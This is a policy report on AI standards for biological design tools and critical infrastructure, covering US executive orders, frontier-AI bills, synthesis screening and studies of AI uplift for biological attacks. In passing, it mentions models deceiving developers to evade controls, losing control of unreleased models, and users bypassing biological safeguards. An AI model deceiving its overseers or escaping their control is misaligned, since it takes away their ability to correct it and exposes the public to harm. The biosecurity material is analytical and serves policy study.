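# AI standards for biotechnology and critical infrastructure

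## What are biological design tools, critical infrastructure and AI standards?

AI standards are written specifications for how people should build, test, supply or run AI systems. Many apply to every kind of AI, but governments have also begun to write separate rules for biotechnology and critical infrastructure. In biotechnology, AI models now help researchers design proteins and DNA. Critical infrastructure means the power grids, water systems and communications networks on which the rest of an economy depends. The two fields have little in common technically. A protein model in a university laboratory and a controller at a pumping station have different users, regulators and ways of failing, so each field has its own vocabulary.

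### Biological design tools

A biological design tool is software, usually an AI model trained on biological data, that predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes. Some sources use the term "AI-enabled biological tool" instead. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to programs that predict a protein's shape, programs that propose new proteins, and programs for work on genetic changes.

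Predicting the shape of proteins is the best-known use of these tools. A protein is a chain of amino acids that a cell assembles by following the instructions in a gene. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold2, which DeepMind released in 2021, takes the order of the amino acids as a string of letters and estimates the positions of the atoms in the folded protein. It also scores how reliable each part of the estimate is. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or longer.

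Protein design runs roughly the other way, from a wanted shape or function to a sequence, and usually involves running several AI tools in a row. With RFdiffusion, a tool from the University of Washington, the user describes what the protein should do, such as attach to a certain patch on a target molecule. The program starts from random positions and refines them step by step until they form a plausible frame for a protein. A second program then proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into that frame, and researchers often run a predictor such as AlphaFold2 to check whether it would.

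Genome language models work on DNA instead. They are trained much like chatbots, learning to predict which of the four DNA bases comes next in a sequence. A prominent example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025. It can score how closely a sequence resembles DNA found in nature, which helps users judge whether a mutation is likely to disrupt a gene. It can also generate a continuation when given the beginning of a sequence.

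Unlike a design tool, a chatbot that answers biology questions is a general-purpose model, one that performs many kinds of task and isn't built for a single field. It takes a question in ordinary language and returns an explanation or advice that a person with little training can read. A design tool returns coordinates, scores or sequences, which are of little use to anyone who doesn't already know what to do with them.

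The two also differ in size and in who builds them. Moulange and colleagues compared RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, with GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. RoseTTAFold has 130 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and would have cost about $10,000 to train at the cloud prices of the time. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters and cost about $63 million to train. The largest design tools have since narrowed the gap, and the biggest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. But academic groups and start-ups still build many design tools, often publishing them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

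The distinction between general-purpose models and design tools is less clear in practice. A general-purpose model working as an agent can run a design tool on a person's behalf and explain the output. Moulange and colleagues expected in 2023 that linking tools together would let less skilled people carry out complex work. It's therefore safest to treat the distinction as describing what a model produces, not what its user can obtain.

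Each of these models produces a file. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing from the research arm of the US Congress, stresses that someone has to synthesise and evaluate an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it is useful. Synthesis and evaluation are also needed to find out whether it is dangerous. A laboratory orders the DNA from a supplier or makes it on a benchtop machine, then puts it into cells and measures whether the resulting protein behaves as the model predicted. Many designs fail this test. Better prediction reduces the number of attempts a laboratory needs, but it doesn't remove the need for testing. The work may take fewer people than it used to, because some autonomous laboratories can run experiments with little or no human participation. When a laboratory orders DNA, the supplier can also check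 the sequence and the customer, a practice known as synthesis screening.

### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

In US law, critical infrastructure means systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economy, or the health or safety of its people. Congress wrote this definition in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks.

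That definition is based on consequences, and officials have found it hard to apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the first national database of such assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the additions included petting zoos and water parks. A later, more selective list had 1,404 entries in May 2021. Partly for this reason, policymakers have shifted some of their attention from protecting particular assets to keeping functions going, so that the loss of any one plant or cable matters less.

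US policy recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, the official list from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes energy, dams, communications, transportation and water, but also financial services, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities such as stadiums. Each sector has a lead federal agency, called its sector risk management agency. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, so a good deal of federal policy depends on their willingness to take part, invest and report incidents that may embarrass them. The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities covers eleven sectors, including space, which is not a separate sector in the United States.

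Utilities use two kinds of computing. Information technology, or office computing, handles information such as bills, payroll and email. Operational technology monitors and controls physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains operational technology through the control loop, which consists of a sensor, a controller and an actuator.

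In a town's water tower, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target set by the operators, and when the level is too low, it sends a command to an actuator, here the motor of a pump. This control loop then repeats, usually without anyone touching it. One cycle of a control loop can take from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process. Operators watch on a screen and can change the target. If the loop fails, the tower can overflow or run dry, whereas a failure of the billing computer makes customers' bills late.

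Such an organisation can use AI close to its machinery or in its business systems. In December 2025, CISA and Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with agencies from five other countries. The guidance sorts AI uses by the Purdue Model, a common scheme that divides a company's equipment into levels, from field devices (0) to business networks (4 and 5). It places mostly predictive models at the lower levels, where they learn from sensor data, for instance to spot a machine that is about to fail. Large language models typically appear at the top levels, where they help with business processes and may analyse data exported from below. "AI in the power grid" can therefore mean a small model inside a controller or an assistant that drafts maintenance schedules, and a fault in the controller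 model can affect the machinery much more directly.

### AI in infrastructure and AI as infrastructure

All of this concerns AI that infrastructure operators use. A separate debate is about whether the AI industry itself, with its laboratories, data centres and chips, should count as critical infrastructure. The two are easy to confuse because infrastructure and AI depend on each other. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that grid operators rely increasingly on AI, while AI relies on data centres that need power, water and telecommunications. But what a water utility should do before it trusts a model is a different policy question from what protection and duties the companies that build models should have.

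The fullest proposal to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector appeared in August 2026. In *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls on the president to do this through a national security memorandum. The sector would include model developers, data centres, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. ARI wants CISA to be the lead agency, as Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. AI companies would have to report cyber incidents under a 2022 law, and intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could with industry. Designation also gives a sector access to federal help, often free, such as incident response and threat intelligence. ARI expects the lead agency to develop security standards with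 industry. For enforceable standards, it wants Congress to direct CISA to set up a task force that would audit data centres and work out the standards with AI companies.

ARI bases its case on a test that CISA proposed for new sectors. Candidates should form a coherent group with a common function, their disruption should be debilitating, existing rules should fall short, and coordination should bring a real benefit. CISA suggested evaluating the bioeconomy as a possible sector, but the White House left it out when it renewed the framework in 2024. Officials explained that its risks "were not unique enough to merit a new sector". ARI argues that AI is different because attackers can poison training data or steal a model's weights, and because so many products depend on a handful of models that one compromise could spread through all of them.

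The third and fourth parts of the test look more open to dispute than the second. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, regards AI as derived from critical infrastructure. He allowed that what makes AI work, such as data centres and communications, is "probably critical", and said the agency was moving away from broad sectors towards specific high-value systems. His view is closer to the narrower proposal in the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (June 2026), which would make only AI data centres the 17th sector. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official who spoke to Johnson, expects at least the most advanced models to be covered one day, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology, but he predicts a turf war over who would lead. The benefit of coordination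 is also less certain than it was. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration in 2025 abolished the legal framework that let companies and agencies discuss infrastructure risks in confidence, and a replacement was still under consideration as of March 2026.

Critics also worry about civil liberties. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups have spent months pushing for designation, and that it would widen the exchange of information about US citizens between AI companies and federal law enforcement. His unnamed sources predict that its main effect would be more surveillance of people who criticise AI. ARI's recommendations concern attacks on models and data centres, but a channel for reporting threats to a data centre could also be used to report people who protest outside it.

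### Standards, and how they come to bind

In this report, a standard is a written specification that a product, process or organisation can be checked against. This checking, by test, inspection or audit, is called conformity assessment. Many documents loosely called standards are guidance, with no fixed list of requirements to pass or fail. NIST, for example, warns readers of its operational technology guide not to use it "purely as a checklist".

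Several kinds of body write these texts:

- NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and does not regulate companies. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* describes its work on AI as measurement science, guidance on testing, and standards. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed NIST to use. NIST's AI work includes a profile for critical infrastructure, which adapts its general risk framework to that field.
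- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Committees of experts draft its texts and the national members vote on them. Its AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, come from joint work with a sister body for electrical technology.
- CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are the European standards bodies. They often work at the request of the European Commission, which can ask them for technical detail to fill out a law.
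- Industry groups write their own. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members make DNA to order, has a common protocol for screening orders and customers.

Nearly all of these texts start out voluntary, meaning that no law, contract or funding condition obliges anyone to follow them. A standard becomes binding when breaking it carries a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of funding or market access, even if its text stays the same.

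The most direct way to give standards legal force is by statute. In 2005 Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards for the US power grid. An industry body drafts them, and once the federal energy regulator approves a standard, a utility that breaks it can be fined. European law often keeps standards voluntary but gives companies a reason to follow them. If a standard was written to support an EU law and is officially recognised for that purpose, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A company that doesn't follow it has to show compliance some other way, which many would rather avoid.

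A government can make compliance with a standard a condition of funding. On November 5, 2026, the White House released a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. According to the Congressional Research Service, all recipients of federal life-science funding must buy this material, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, and NIST is to write the standards and test protocols. Suppliers must therefore meet the standard to sell to these recipients, but the requirement does not apply to companies that neither take federal money nor sell to anyone who does. The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of biological design tools.

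Procurement is similar, except that the government is the buyer. US defence contracts, for instance, require many suppliers to follow a NIST publication on protecting sensitive information. Licensing is stricter, because a business can't operate without the licence. The US nuclear regulator has written parts of an engineering society's code for boilers and pressure vessels into its rules, and nuclear plant operators must comply as a condition of their licences.

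Courts can also give a voluntary standard legal effect, though less predictably. When someone sues over an accident, the judge or jury has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a well-known standard is evidence of what careful companies do. A company that ignores the standard may therefore have to pay damages even if no official required it to comply. Following common practice does not always protect a company from liability either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats lacked working radios, which could have received a weather warning, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

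## Why write AI rules for particular sectors?

The pairing of biotechnology with critical infrastructure in US AI policy goes back largely to *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30. The order covered AI in fields from hiring to immigration, and its opening principles directed agencies to address AI's "most pressing security risks", including those in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. It lasted less than fifteen months, but the current federal rule on buying synthetic DNA derives from it.

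### From the 2023 order to the 2025 plan

For infrastructure, the order started with risk assessments and was meant to lead to mandatory rules. The agencies responsible for each sector had to assess, within 90 days and then every year, how AI might expose it to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security then had to incorporate NIST's general AI risk framework into safety guidelines for owners and operators. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, the White House was to coordinate steps "to mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". Biden only encouraged independent regulators, such as the federal energy regulator, to consider mandating guidelines too.

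Biden commissioned studies of how people might misuse AI to make biological weapons, and gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for synthesis screening. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Screening had until then been voluntary, according to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the health department's 2010 guidance was not binding.

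The order also required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), and about the results of its safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Without the lower threshold, the order would not have covered even the largest biological design tools. Evo 2, for example, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, which is about twenty times the biological threshold but a fiftieth of the general one.

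President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. That July, the White House explained why in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It wrote that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", according to the excerpts in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition by the Center for a New American Security.

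The plan nevertheless kept the DNA rule and made it stricter. Every institution with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and the government would create ways to enforce this (Hopkins, *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*). Biden's order had suggested that a supplier's own attestation could be enough. The plan's stated reason was that AI might open "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens and other biomolecules" (quoted in Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*). In May 2025, Trump had already ordered the science office to revise or replace Biden's screening framework within 90 days (order text in Ballotpedia, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). The replacement, the national policy of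 November 5, 2026, took eighteen months.

Trump's AI plan kept the concern about infrastructure but dropped the route to mandatory guidelines. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* reports that the plan encourages infrastructure operators to use AI against hackers while recognising that attackers can manipulate the AI too. The plan also calls for preparation to minimise the damage from an AI failure to critical services. NIST was to bring companies and researchers together to work on national AI standards for fields such as energy, healthcare and agriculture. The reason for these standards was quite different from Biden's. The excerpts that CNAS published attribute the slow uptake of AI in critical sectors partly to a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. Standards could therefore help a power company adopt AI as well as avoid bad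 systems.

### Testing the argument for sector rules

Neither administration set out its reasoning as a formal argument. Assembled from what officials and analysts have said, the case for sector rules looks something like this:

1. Misuse or failure of AI in these sectors could do very great harm, much of it to people who had no say in how anyone used the AI.
2. How dangerous a model is depends on where people use it, and for what.
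3. Each sector has a physical or institutional point at which somebody can check before harm occurs.
4. Regulators who know the sector already exist.
5. Governments can pass narrow rules when broad ones stall.

If all of this holds, governments should write AI rules sector by sector and start with these two.

One reason to regulate AI in these sectors is the scale of harm it could do. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank, where a failed model may produce a needless fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where the supply might fail. An outbreak, likewise, spreads to people who never dealt with the laboratory or the DNA supplier. Companies that don't bear such harm themselves tend to spend too little on preventing it. How much AI raises either danger is an empirical question, and in biology a disputed one. But harm to outsiders is a reason for regulation of some kind, and doesn't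 favour sector rules over general ones. The Federal Register text of Biden's order gave three examples of what makes a general-purpose model dangerous: help with weapons such as biological ones, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control, which isn't specific to any sector.

The danger clearly depends on the setting in infrastructure, but less clearly in biology. A language model that drafts maintenance schedules becomes a much more serious risk once someone connects it to the valves. In biology, a model keeps its hazardous capabilities wherever it is used, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, but the users vary. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed the biological safeguards on its models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the company called them "working scientists" and did not assert that they meant harm. A developer looking at such conversations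 may struggle to tell a vaccine project from a weapons project. A DNA supplier has somewhat more information, because it has the sequence and can ask which institution the customer works for.

The DNA order is also the best example of a checkpoint, since a design has to become physical material before it can hurt anyone. CSIS identifies a second checkpoint in biology, the safeguards that developers build into their models, but only the DNA check is specific to the sector. Checking orders against lists of known hazards may miss new sequences. In infrastructure, the checkpoint is the operator's decision about whether to install a system, what equipment it may control, and whether staff can take over. That check works best early. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer people to step in, and warn that utilities will find it prohibitively costly to undo bad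 choices once they have built AI into their operations.

Much of infrastructure has expert regulators, though many lead agencies coordinate their sectors more than they regulate them, and regulators who understand turbines may not understand neural networks. I think biological design tools mostly lack expert regulators.

The Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal biosafety or biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme covering listed pathogens and toxins. A July 2026 White House policy on high-risk research excludes purely computational work, including writing design software, unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain foreign countries. Much of the government's relevant expertise is at NIST, which isn't a regulator, and its AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS warned that the administration had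 proposed cutting both their budgets.

The claim that narrow rules pass more easily has the weakest support. In its favour, the DNA funding condition outlasted Biden's order, while the broad reporting duty for developers ended with it. But those were executive actions, and in Congress the narrow bills have stalled along with the broad ones. AI companies, researchers and some DNA suppliers jointly asked Congress in 2026 to make synthesis screening mandatory, but it has not done so. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

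Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed general laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required risk assessments and outside audits before release, and would have banned models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which is also general but mostly requires disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that across the states up to June 2026, the most demanding bills likewise failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Whether a bill becomes law seems to depend more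 on how much it requires of companies than on how many sectors it covers.

### Misuse in biology, failure in infrastructure

The argument above applies to both sectors, but they need different kinds of rules. The main worry in biology is that someone will deliberately do harm with a tool that works as designed. Infrastructure operators want their systems to work, so the main worry there is that a tool will fail, either on its own or because of an attack.

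Greater accuracy usually makes a model safer in a pump controller, where errors are the danger, but it makes a model more dangerous in the hands of someone trying to make a pathogen. Tests for infrastructure therefore measure unreliability, while tests for biology partly measure abilities that make a model less safe.

It also changes how far a regulator can rely on the person being checked. A utility loses money and customers when its systems break, so it has its own reasons to follow a good standard and learn from other utilities' accidents. Those reasons may be too weak, because much of the harm from an outage falls on hospitals and households. Synthesis screening, by contrast, has to work against a customer who may be lying. If engineers publish the faults they find in a controller, other utilities can fix theirs, but a public list of what a screening system misses would help attackers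 evade it.

The division isn't perfect. Someone who uses a general-purpose model to break into a water utility is an outsider misusing AI, much as in biology. Laboratories also have to worry about their own staff. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists insiders as one way around the physical barriers that still limit biological misuse.

### Why not regulate the developers instead?

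The rival approach is to regulate frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, regardless of how customers use those models. A developer may sell the same model to a water utility, a hospital and a biotechnology start-up. Under sector rules, three regulators might ask for overlapping tests of it, and none of them might have enough access to examine it properly. The developer knows how it trained the model, can test it once, and can change the model's behaviour for every customer. There are also far fewer frontier developers than utilities, and a small water utility can hardly examine a large language model on its own.

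Sector rules also leave gaps. A rule for DNA suppliers or power companies would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control before release. On September 16, 2026, ARI and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards with mandatory independent audits. They cited incidents that summer involving multiple AI agents, and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

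However, a developer can't see everything a customer connects to its model and doesn't know the customer's plant. A compliance programme built for a company with billions in revenue would make little sense for the university groups behind many design tools. A general regulator would also have to start almost from nothing, while some sector regulators have operated for decades. An earlier draft of the main House bill would have given CAISI $100 million a year and a quasi-regulatory role, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

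Several proposals combine the two approaches. The Belfer Center report recommends licensed auditors for frontier models, screening of all but the shortest DNA orders, and federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 likewise pairs duties for developers with measures to help society withstand biological and cyber threats. Combining them looks sensible because each approach roughly makes up for the other's weaknesses, but how much sector law a country needs depends on what its general laws already cover.

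### What the general laws and bills would catch

California's SB 53, now in force, requires covered companies to publish documents showing how they follow safety practices and to report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects whistleblowers (TechBriefly, *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53*, 2025). The state attorney general can seek civil penalties. California is still deciding how to carry out the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those decisions to influence AI policy elsewhere.

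*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Measure | Status on December 4, 2026 | Main demand on developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Publish safety practices and report severe incidents |
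| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23; since revised | Undergo independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate December 3 | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators |

The original FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties and, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records, went to two House committees. Its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version. Three House members first published the SAFE AI Act as an outline on November 19, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It is now the only one of these bills with a Republican backer. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early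 January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

In biology, these measures target the large AI companies' chatbots and agents. SB 53 requires a company to disclose how it handles the risk that its model helps someone make a weapon, but does not let the state stop the model's release. MONITOR would require approval before release. SAFE would go further by having officials test models before the company even used them internally. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined adequate risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model that was very useful across the economy might pass that test despite adding some biological risk, whereas a biosecurity regulator would probably start from the biological risk.

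The four measures would not cover most biological design tools. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July FRONTIER bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 uses the same threshold, and even Evo 2 falls far below it. MONITOR and SAFE are also aimed at the most advanced models, so they probably wouldn't cover a university's protein design tool either. None of the four would require DNA suppliers to check orders. Someone could therefore design a sequence with an uncovered tool and order it from a supplier outside the federal funding rule without these measures applying to either step.

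The general measures deal better with attacks on infrastructure than with failures in it. They would cover a frontier model that is good at finding weaknesses in a utility's software. The July version of FRONTIER would also have given the government some early warning. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that three of the bill's four triggers for an incident report require no actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, and loss of control. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could matter if an AI agent damaged a power company's network without anyone telling it to.

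But the small predictive models that run near pumps and turbines are far less advanced than frontier models. None of these measures would require a utility to test such a model on its own equipment or to keep staff who can run the plant by hand. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

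General rules don't eliminate duplication either. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer could answer to the federal government, California, New York and Illinois for the same model. Anthropic has pitched Congress a draft bill that would override some state laws. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the details. The government could block a model only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Politico found that the language mirrored California's laws. This definition covers a biological attack but not a blackout caused by an ordinary error in a utility's AI, however many people the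 blackout harms.

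## How much does AI add to biological risk?

The claim that AI makes biological attacks more dangerous can mean that AI helps people with little training do what specialists can already do, or that it helps specialists make something worse than they could make today. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, calls the first lowering the barriers to entry and the second raising the ceiling of harm.

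General-purpose models mostly affect the barriers to carrying out an attack, because they can help a beginner troubleshoot failed experiments. Biological design tools have more effect on how much harm an attack could do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some of these tools could make deadlier attacks possible by advancing the science, without making an attack any easier for a beginner. The Belfer Center considers lower barriers the more immediate danger.

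Researchers use the word "uplift" for the ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what they could do without it, so evidence of uplift requires a comparison. For novices, the best evidence would be an experiment in which untrained people do real laboratory work, some with a model and others with only the internet, and a larger share of those with the model succeed. For specialists, researchers would have to show that a design made with AI works, that a competent team without AI could not have produced it with similar effort, and that it is better in some way that matters for harm. Nobody can ethically run either experiment with a dangerous pathogen, so researchers use harmless substitutes. So far, they have come much closer to the ideal experiment for novices than for specialists.

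### What novices managed in the laboratory

Early studies tested what people could write down. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several of them. An OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain in accuracy over internet access alone, small enough to be due to chance. RAND, a research organisation, compared attack plans people wrote with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Neither study tested whether people could do the laboratory work, and both used models that are now several generations old.

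In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how access to AI affects novices' performance in a laboratory. In summer 2025 they recruited 153 people from around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally stop dangerous biology requests.

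Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Everyone got safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no training in laboratory technique. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks in the workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%).

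Too few people finished for this result to show that AI gives novices no uplift. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. They also split the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. A large effect from mid-2025 models on people like the participants therefore looks unlikely, but a modest one looks fairly likely.

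Records of what participants did give some idea why the effect wasn't larger. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but did worse at analysing sequences and recommending materials, where a novice is unlikely to notice a wrong answer. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

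The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could have made its result overstate or understate the risk. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and more practised users might have benefited more from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders with a seat on the trial's advisory board; funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

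### Why tests on a screen look more alarming

Written and computer-based tests give a very different impression. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks specialised questions about laboratory problems, while virologists answering within their own areas of expertise scored 22.1%. They also describe a 2026 study in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks done entirely on a computer.

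That figure and the 1.4 from the laboratory trial measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Someone who answers a question correctly on a screen can still contaminate the cells. Experts also write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice at a bench often doesn't know what to ask. Chan and colleagues advise against comparing uplift estimates across such different kinds of study. They conclude that uplift exists but mainly affects digital work.

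How much a model adds to the risk also depends on who uses it. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, since they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists already know the basics and mostly gain speed and breadth. One system they describe, CRISPR-GPT, helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. If they are right, the largest uplift may go to people between novices and specialists, many of whom the 2025 trial's entry rules would have excluded. A state weapons programme might gain little relative to what it can already do, but a small improvement there could matter more than a large one for a lone amateur.

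Participants in the trial started in June 2025 with the models then available and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and the leading models of December 2026 are more than a year newer than most of those tested. Novices have also had more time to learn how to use them. For a novice today, the trial's estimate is therefore more likely too low than too high, but finding out by how much would require another trial.

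Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that biosecurity researchers overrate tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice, and that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus from DNA. This is evidence that the models' instructions are good, but it doesn't show that a beginner could follow them. Most of the 153 novices struggled to follow instructions.

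### What design tools have produced

In April 2025 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, assessed what AI design tools could contribute to a biological attack. Its report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, considers three cases, from simple to complex.

- **Toxins and other single molecules.** Tools could already design and redesign these. The committee expected any harm to stay local, because a toxin doesn't spread from person to person as an infection does.
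- **Changes to an existing pathogen.** Tools might predict some specific features related to how severe a disease is. But the data were too thin, and the interactions too complicated, for them to do this well.
- **A virus designed from scratch.** No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

Five months later, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute posted the first results of an experiment that tested the limits of that last judgement. King, Driscoll and colleagues used the Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, with a small, well-studied phage as the template. *Science* published their paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, in August 2026. *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the models generated about 700,000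 candidates and that the researchers chose 285 and had their DNA made. Sixteen of these, or about one in 18, produced working viruses. Some attacked *E. coli* bacteria more effectively than the original phage did, and combinations of them overcame bacterial strains that had become resistant to it. This could be valuable in medicine, where antibiotic resistance is a growing problem.

The experiment doesn't quite refute the committee. King and colleagues started from a template, and the new phages are more than 90% similar to existing ones, as Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports. Phages were also a favourable case. Their genomes are tiny, the models had learned from more than two million of them, and a researcher can quickly see whether the bacteria in a dish are dying. None of this holds to the same degree for a virus that infects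 people. It would also need several other traits to cause an epidemic, and a new sequence doesn't show that it has any of them. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found no published study in which anyone had used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed by experiment that it worked.

Still, a genome is much harder to design than a protein, because a single mutation can make the whole genome fail. Someone using the committee's assessment to predict the next few years would probably not have expected sixteen working viruses by September.

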